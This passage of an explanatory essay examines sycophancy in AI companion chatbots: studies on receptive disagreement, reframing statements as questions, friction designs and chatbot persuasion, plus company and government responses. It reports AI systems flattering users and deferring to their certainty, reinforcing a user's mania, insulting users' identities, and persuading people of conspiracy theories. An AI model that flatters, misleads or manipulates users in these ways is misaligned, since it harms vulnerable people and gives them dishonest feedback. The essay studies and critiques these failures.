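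The name doctors give a condition can affect a patient's care. The 13-year-old girl recovered from her mania in three weeks, then became depressed about two months after she first went to hospital, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. If they had labeled her illness as caused only by the chatbot, they might have confiscated her phone and stopped watching for another episode.

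## Design choices between mirroring and challenge

In the case Shah and Morrin describe, another language model did better than GPT-4o by advising the man to see a doctor, but he consulted it only after he had recovered from his mania. If he had asked it while he believed that his brain had been perfected, he might have taken the advice as an insult and returned to the chatbot that agreed with him.

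Designers of AI companions face a conflict between making users feel safe and protecting them from harm. The conflict is more serious when users' openness depends heavily on not being judged and when they react badly to disagreement.

### Openness with a listener that doesn't judge

In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had 239 adults answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer and others that a person did. People who believed it was a computer said they were less afraid of disclosing things and less concerned with making a good impression. They also showed more sadness on their faces, and observers judged them more willing to open up. These differences depended on what participants believed about the interviewer, regardless of who or what was actually operating it.

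The interviewer produced this effect without having to agree with anyone. People seem to have relaxed because no human was forming an opinion of them, which would be equally true with a chatbot that disagreed. A companion might therefore be able to contradict its users while preserving much of their sense of safety. The experiment can't confirm this, because the interviewer was there to ask questions, not dispute the answers.

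Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people chat with a person, but told some of them that their partner was a chatbot. Participants disclosed about equally intimate things, and benefited about equally from doing so, whether they were told the partner was a chatbot or a person.

### Does challenge drive users away?

People tend to prefer agreement when they can choose. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, 54.6% picked the affirming chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the cooler GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days and then made GPT-5 warmer. But users had lost a familiar personality as well as an agreeable one, so the protest doesn't show how they would have reacted if the same companion had disagreed with them more.

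By contrast, people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. All these findings concern preferences and complaints. They don't measure how many users left a companion after it disagreed with them, which is the figure a company would most want.

### Four ways to challenge the same message

Suppose the man whose sister didn't answer his text says again that she has always despised him, and asks for help writing a message to cut her off. A chatbot could challenge him in at least four ways.

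| Form of challenge | A possible reply | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| A question | "What else could explain why she didn't answer?" | He can reply "Nothing", and he still doesn't know what the chatbot makes of his claim |
| Another reading | "She may have seen it at work and forgotten. Has that happened before?" | The chatbot is guessing, and if she has been cruel for years, it is making excuses for her |
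| Plain disagreement | "One unanswered text doesn't show that she despises you." | He may feel judged and stop talking about her |
| A refusal to continue | "I won't help you write that message tonight." | He may send a worse one by himself or ask another chatbot |

The plain disagreement is the easiest of the first three replies to defend, though it sounds the harshest. It concerns only the strength of the user's evidence, so it is true whatever the sister feels. The gentler second reply relies on a guess about a woman the chatbot knows nothing about. To avoid both harshness and guesswork, a designer could add a marked reflection of the user's feeling to the disagreement: "You sound hurt, and one unanswered text doesn't show that she despises you."

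Refusal makes most sense when a user is about to do something they can't easily undo, but it also gives up whatever influence the chatbot had. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected complaints from social media for *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* Users described blocked messages and forced resets as disruptive, and deleted conversations as the loss of a shared history. A refusal that gives its reason and leaves the conversation open would probably do less damage than one that deletes it.

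### Disagreeing while showing understanding

Conversational receptiveness is psychologists' term for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive speaker can still disagree, but hedges claims, points out areas of agreement, acknowledges the other person's perspective and phrases things positively. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) tested whether this language makes criticism easier to accept.

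In one study, 200 people saw pairs of replies to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Both replies said they were, but a language model had rewritten one to be more receptive. When the original came from a person, the rewrite raised quality ratings by 1.5 points out of 7. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewritten reply, and said they would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote it. The results were similar among participants who also thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain them.

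When the original came from a chatbot, the rewrite raised quality by only 0.13 points. The chatbots' replies were already much more receptive than the Reddit comments, which left less to improve. The participants were also bystanders guessing how someone else would take criticism. Hedges can soften a verdict but also make it less clear, and the experiment didn't test whether the person at fault would understand that he was at fault.

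Making a model receptive can change its verdict too. To detect this, Isley and colleagues described each quarrel to a model twice, once from the user's perspective and once in a neutral third person, and calculated

deference = share of quarrels in which the user's version gets less blame + ½ × share in which both get the same

A score of 0.5 means that the model doesn't lean towards the user on average. (It could still be inconsistent, if it leaned towards some users and against as many others.)

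| Model | Usual behaviour | Told to be more receptive | Judges first, then rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Instructing both models to be receptive made them more lenient towards the user. The last column shows a different method, in which the model wrote its ordinary answer and then used a separate tool to rephrase it without changing the judgment. This made both models far more receptive but hardly changed their deference. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had learned how to sound and what to answer at the same time, which may be why warmth made them less accurate. Rephrasing the answer in a separate step seems to avoid much of that problem, at least for moral advice in a single reply.

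The study also exposes a weakness in tests of sycophancy. Isley and colleagues rewrote human comments to be more receptive, and 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. The rewrites still scored as much more sycophantic on a combination of standard measures, three of them from ELEPHANT, because those measures count validation, indirectness and positive language. Some of the gap between chatbots and people on such tests therefore comes from differences in tone. ELEPHANT's other test, which checks whether a model sides with both parties to a quarrel, avoids this problem because it compares verdicts.

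### Turning statements into questions

A developer can also change what the model receives. For *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that expressed or denied the same idea with varying certainty, then sent all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two language models graded the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

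Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to plain statements scored higher, those to statements with "I believe" higher still, and those to statements with "I am convinced" highest. Part of the gap between questions and statements is unavoidable, because a question alone gives the model no opinion to agree with. The differences among statements are more informative because they show that models defer more to people who sound more certain, and these people may most need a second opinion.

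The researchers then compared ways of reducing sycophancy. The numbers below are estimates from their statistical model, and lower means less sycophantic.

| What happened before the model answered a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| It repeated the statement | 1.13 |
| It repeated the statement, with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| It turned the statement into a question | 0.16 |
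| A separate model turned the statement into a question and passed on only the question | −0.55 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked better than telling the model not to flatter. The last version probably works best because the answering model's input doesn't show how convinced the user is.

In a companion, this method would turn "My sister has always despised me" into something like "Has the sister always despised her brother?" A model can say something useful about couples and languages, but it has no information about this sister, and the rewritten question leaves out the man's hurt. Dubois and colleagues warn that reframing could make replies seem less empathetic or change what a user meant. A developer might have the model use the rewritten question to form a judgment and the original message to decide how to express it, which would resemble the two-step method of Isley and colleagues.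 The tests also used artificial single messages, and the graders didn't check whether the answers were right.

*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of advice on romantic relationships, found that follow-up questioning could make a model less validating but also deepen its agreement with the user's moral stance. Some questions also contain an opinion, such as "She despises me, doesn't she?"

### Making the user do more of the thinking

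Designers use "friction" to mean obstacles that deliberately slow people down. For *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots that added friction to every exchange and had 24 people use them for short writing tasks. Three of the designs could be adapted to a companion.

- Elenchus never gave answers and replied only with Socratic questions that challenged the user's premises.
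- User Echo made people draft their own answer before the chatbot gave feedback and added ideas.
- Less is More limited the chatbot to one sentence at a time.

Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six designs made people feel that the writing was more their own, but also made the tasks slower and harder. People who used Elenchus later recalled about twice as much of what they had written, but they needed almost twice as long to write it. User Echo increased frustration least, though it didn't significantly improve recall.

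Elenchus annoyed one participant who already knew what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts". Others liked its questions when they hadn't yet formed a view. This makes it harder to use questions against false beliefs, since people who are already convinced are the most likely to find them pointless. People also evaded the frictions. When a chatbot required at least 20 words, one participant padded his requests with strings of repeated letters.

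Before commenting on the unanswered text, a companion could borrow from User Echo by asking the man to write what his sister might say about it. This would bring in her perspective, whereas the affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rarely mentioned the other person's. But he might write only what he already suspects, and a writing exercise is a poor guide to how somebody upset at midnight would react to such a request.

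### Deliberately disagreeable companions

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) made an early case for much stronger challenge, asking whether rude, dismissive or confrontational systems might sometimes help people question their assumptions, build resilience or set better boundaries. They drew on their own experiments with chatbots and a workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic systems. This work shows the kinds of systems designers can imagine but provides little evidence about whether they help users.

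In one experiment, an author described a personal difficulty to a standard model, which offered sympathy and a list of suggestions. This kept the author chatting but didn't relieve the distress. A different chatbot asked, more or less, why the author was even thinking about the problem, and the author put the phone down and did something else. Another trial by the same researchers went less well, when a model declared that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea".

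Cai and colleagues proposed three conditions for antagonistic AI systems. Users should consent to the antagonism, and the system should check whether the moment is suitable and frame the exchange, for instance as a role-play. Some Character.AI users reported enjoying opposition that they had set up themselves, which fits the first condition. But requiring consent also limits the method, because a man who is certain he is right about his sister has little reason to switch on a companion that will challenge him.

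Some users of existing companions have complained about unwanted opposition. Xiao and colleagues analysed 146 posts from 2023 and 2024 in which users described conflicts they had found harmful. In one, a user said she was a lesbian and the companion suggested that she try being bisexual. In another, a companion told a woman that she wasn't a real woman because of her clothes. These companions weren't mirroring their users, but they weren't protecting them from harm either. Challenging who someone is differs greatly from challenging their inference about an unanswered text.

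The researchers then gave 22 experienced users a browser extension called Minion for a week. During staged conflicts with a companion, it suggested four replies, ranging from gentle persuasion to setting a boundary. Participants combined soft and firm approaches, but repeatedly restating boundaries wore them down. Xiao and colleagues argue that such conflicts are one-sided because the companion risks nothing, may forget what the two have agreed, and can apologise on request without being accountable. They conclude that companies should prevent some of these harms rather than leave users to negotiate with a program.

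Opposing its user isn't enough to make a companion an object the user can use, in Winnicott's sense. It would also have to stay steady and remember what happened, and the companions in these complaints often did neither.

### Answering a believer's own reasons

The best evidence that a chatbot can change a firmly held belief comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used a four-step procedure to test 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

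1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing.
2. An AI summarised this in a sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their mind, answered their particular reasons over three rounds. A comparison group discussed something unrelated with it.
4. The participant rated the belief again.

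Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the middle of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

The AI began by restating the person's view, much as a Rogerian therapist would, and then disagreed with it. Later experiments by the same group suggest that the disagreement produced most of the persuasive effect, which largely disappeared when they told the AI not to use facts or evidence. In another replication, the effect was about as strong when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so it doesn't seem to depend on people trusting machines more.

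The same method can also spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safety restrictions removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly the same. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy, and they trusted AI more after talking to it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief.

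So learning someone's reasons makes a chatbot persuasive in either direction, and a companion that has stored months of a user's reasons could be even more persuasive. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate is a useful safeguard when there is public evidence, such as engineering reports on a collapsed building, but there is none about the man's sister. These participants also weren't psychotic. Clinicians treating delusions usually avoid both endorsing them and arguing against them directly, and respond to the distress instead, so a debate that works on a conspiracy theorist could fail or backfire with a patient like Ms. A.

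### Social friction and the need for support

The social psychologist Anat Perry wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary accompanying Cheng and colleagues' article in *Science*. By social friction she means the discomfort of hearing from other people that we have hurt them or got something wrong. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American. She thinks people who get distorted feedback from a chatbot learn less about how to get along with others. Myra Cheng, who has a similar worry, told Stanford University (2026) that "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people."

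Perry's argument resembles Kohut's idea of optimal frustration, but it applies to adults and doesn't require that flattery deeply damage the user. Someone who never hears that an excuse sounded feeble will go on making it. The evidence so far supports only part of this argument. Chatbots' verdicts shift people's judgments of a quarrel, but no trial has followed users long enough to see whether their social skills decline.

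The argument also applies more to people than to chatbots. If the man's sister tells him that his accusation hurt her, he learns something about her and has a relationship to repair. A chatbot can tell him the accusation was unfair and explain why, but it can't give him her reaction. Perry's case is therefore a better reason for a companion to encourage him to talk to his sister than to argue with him.

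One reply to Perry is that friction helps people who have enough support to tolerate it. Someone who is isolated or in acute distress may have only one listener, and is left without support if that listener starts by correcting him. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour in about 10% of the user discussions it analysed. One person, writing as a mental health professional, defended ChatGPT's affirmations as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

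But support doesn't require agreement, as Rogers's approach shows. A supportive first reply can acknowledge that the man is hurt and ask whether he is safe without judging his sister. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to open with a correction, but a much weaker reason never to make one. A chatbot that gives support in every reply and always postpones the difficult part has become an affirming chatbot. Postponing is also risky because models behave worst in long conversations.

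In Li's trial, the supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a diary did. A 2026 Fortune essay on that result argues that people need to feel that they matter to others, which support on demand can't provide. A housebound person may reasonably answer that a chatbot, unlike a diary, replies. For such users, the most useful challenge might be to ask whom they could call, rather than to dispute their opinions.

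### What companies have done

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly, and endorsed such bad ideas, that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. It thought memory might also have contributed in some cases. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company promised to add one and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

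In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" that come from users. The failed update fits that description well. It is also consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training added little sycophancy in small models, because whether a training stage does harm can depend on the signals it uses.

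OpenAI has also given users more control over ChatGPT's manner. By the end of 2025 they could choose among personalities such as "Friendly", "Candid" and "Cynical", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm separately. These settings concern style, so in principle a warm chatbot could still disagree with its user. Research on warmth and receptiveness suggests that companies need to check that it does, since instructions about manner can also change a model's judgments. The settings also leave the choice of manner to users, who may pick whatever feels best.

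OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or change position just to agree with them, although they may empathise with why someone holds a view. A revision in October 2025 added that the models should support users' ties to other people and avoid reinforcing delusions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not flatter users or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support, and users can ask it for harsher feedback.

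Models don't always meet the aims stated in these documents. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Its criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate to merit. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of the conversations contained sycophancy, but the share rose to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. In those two areas, Claude can usually rely only on what the user says.

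### What governments have done

In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and the maker of Replika, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies for safety tests before release, audits by outsiders who could publish their findings freely, and warnings to users who had received harmful replies. The letter isn't legally binding, but the attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws.

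The first US laws on AI companions contain much less about agreement with users. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companions to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Companions must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's, which took effect in January 2026, requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the companion for a human. It also requires that minors be reminded every three hours to take a break, and it lets people harmed by violations sue. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that come closer to addressing mirroring, since they would stop providers from designing such services to replace social contact or make users dependent.

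Reminders that a companion is a program may do little to protect users, who can know this and still be attached to it or swayed by it. For some lonely users, the reminder is the painful part. The crisis procedures are easier to justify because they require a companion to stop just following the user's lead when that is most dangerous.

Cheng and colleagues want regulators to treat sycophancy as a distinct category of harm, and propose auditing a model's behaviour before its release. If auditors penalised every validating phrase, a company could pass by making its companion colder, even if the companion still sided with the user. An audit that presented a model with the same quarrel from each side would be harder to pass that way, and would still let companies make companions that disagree kindly.
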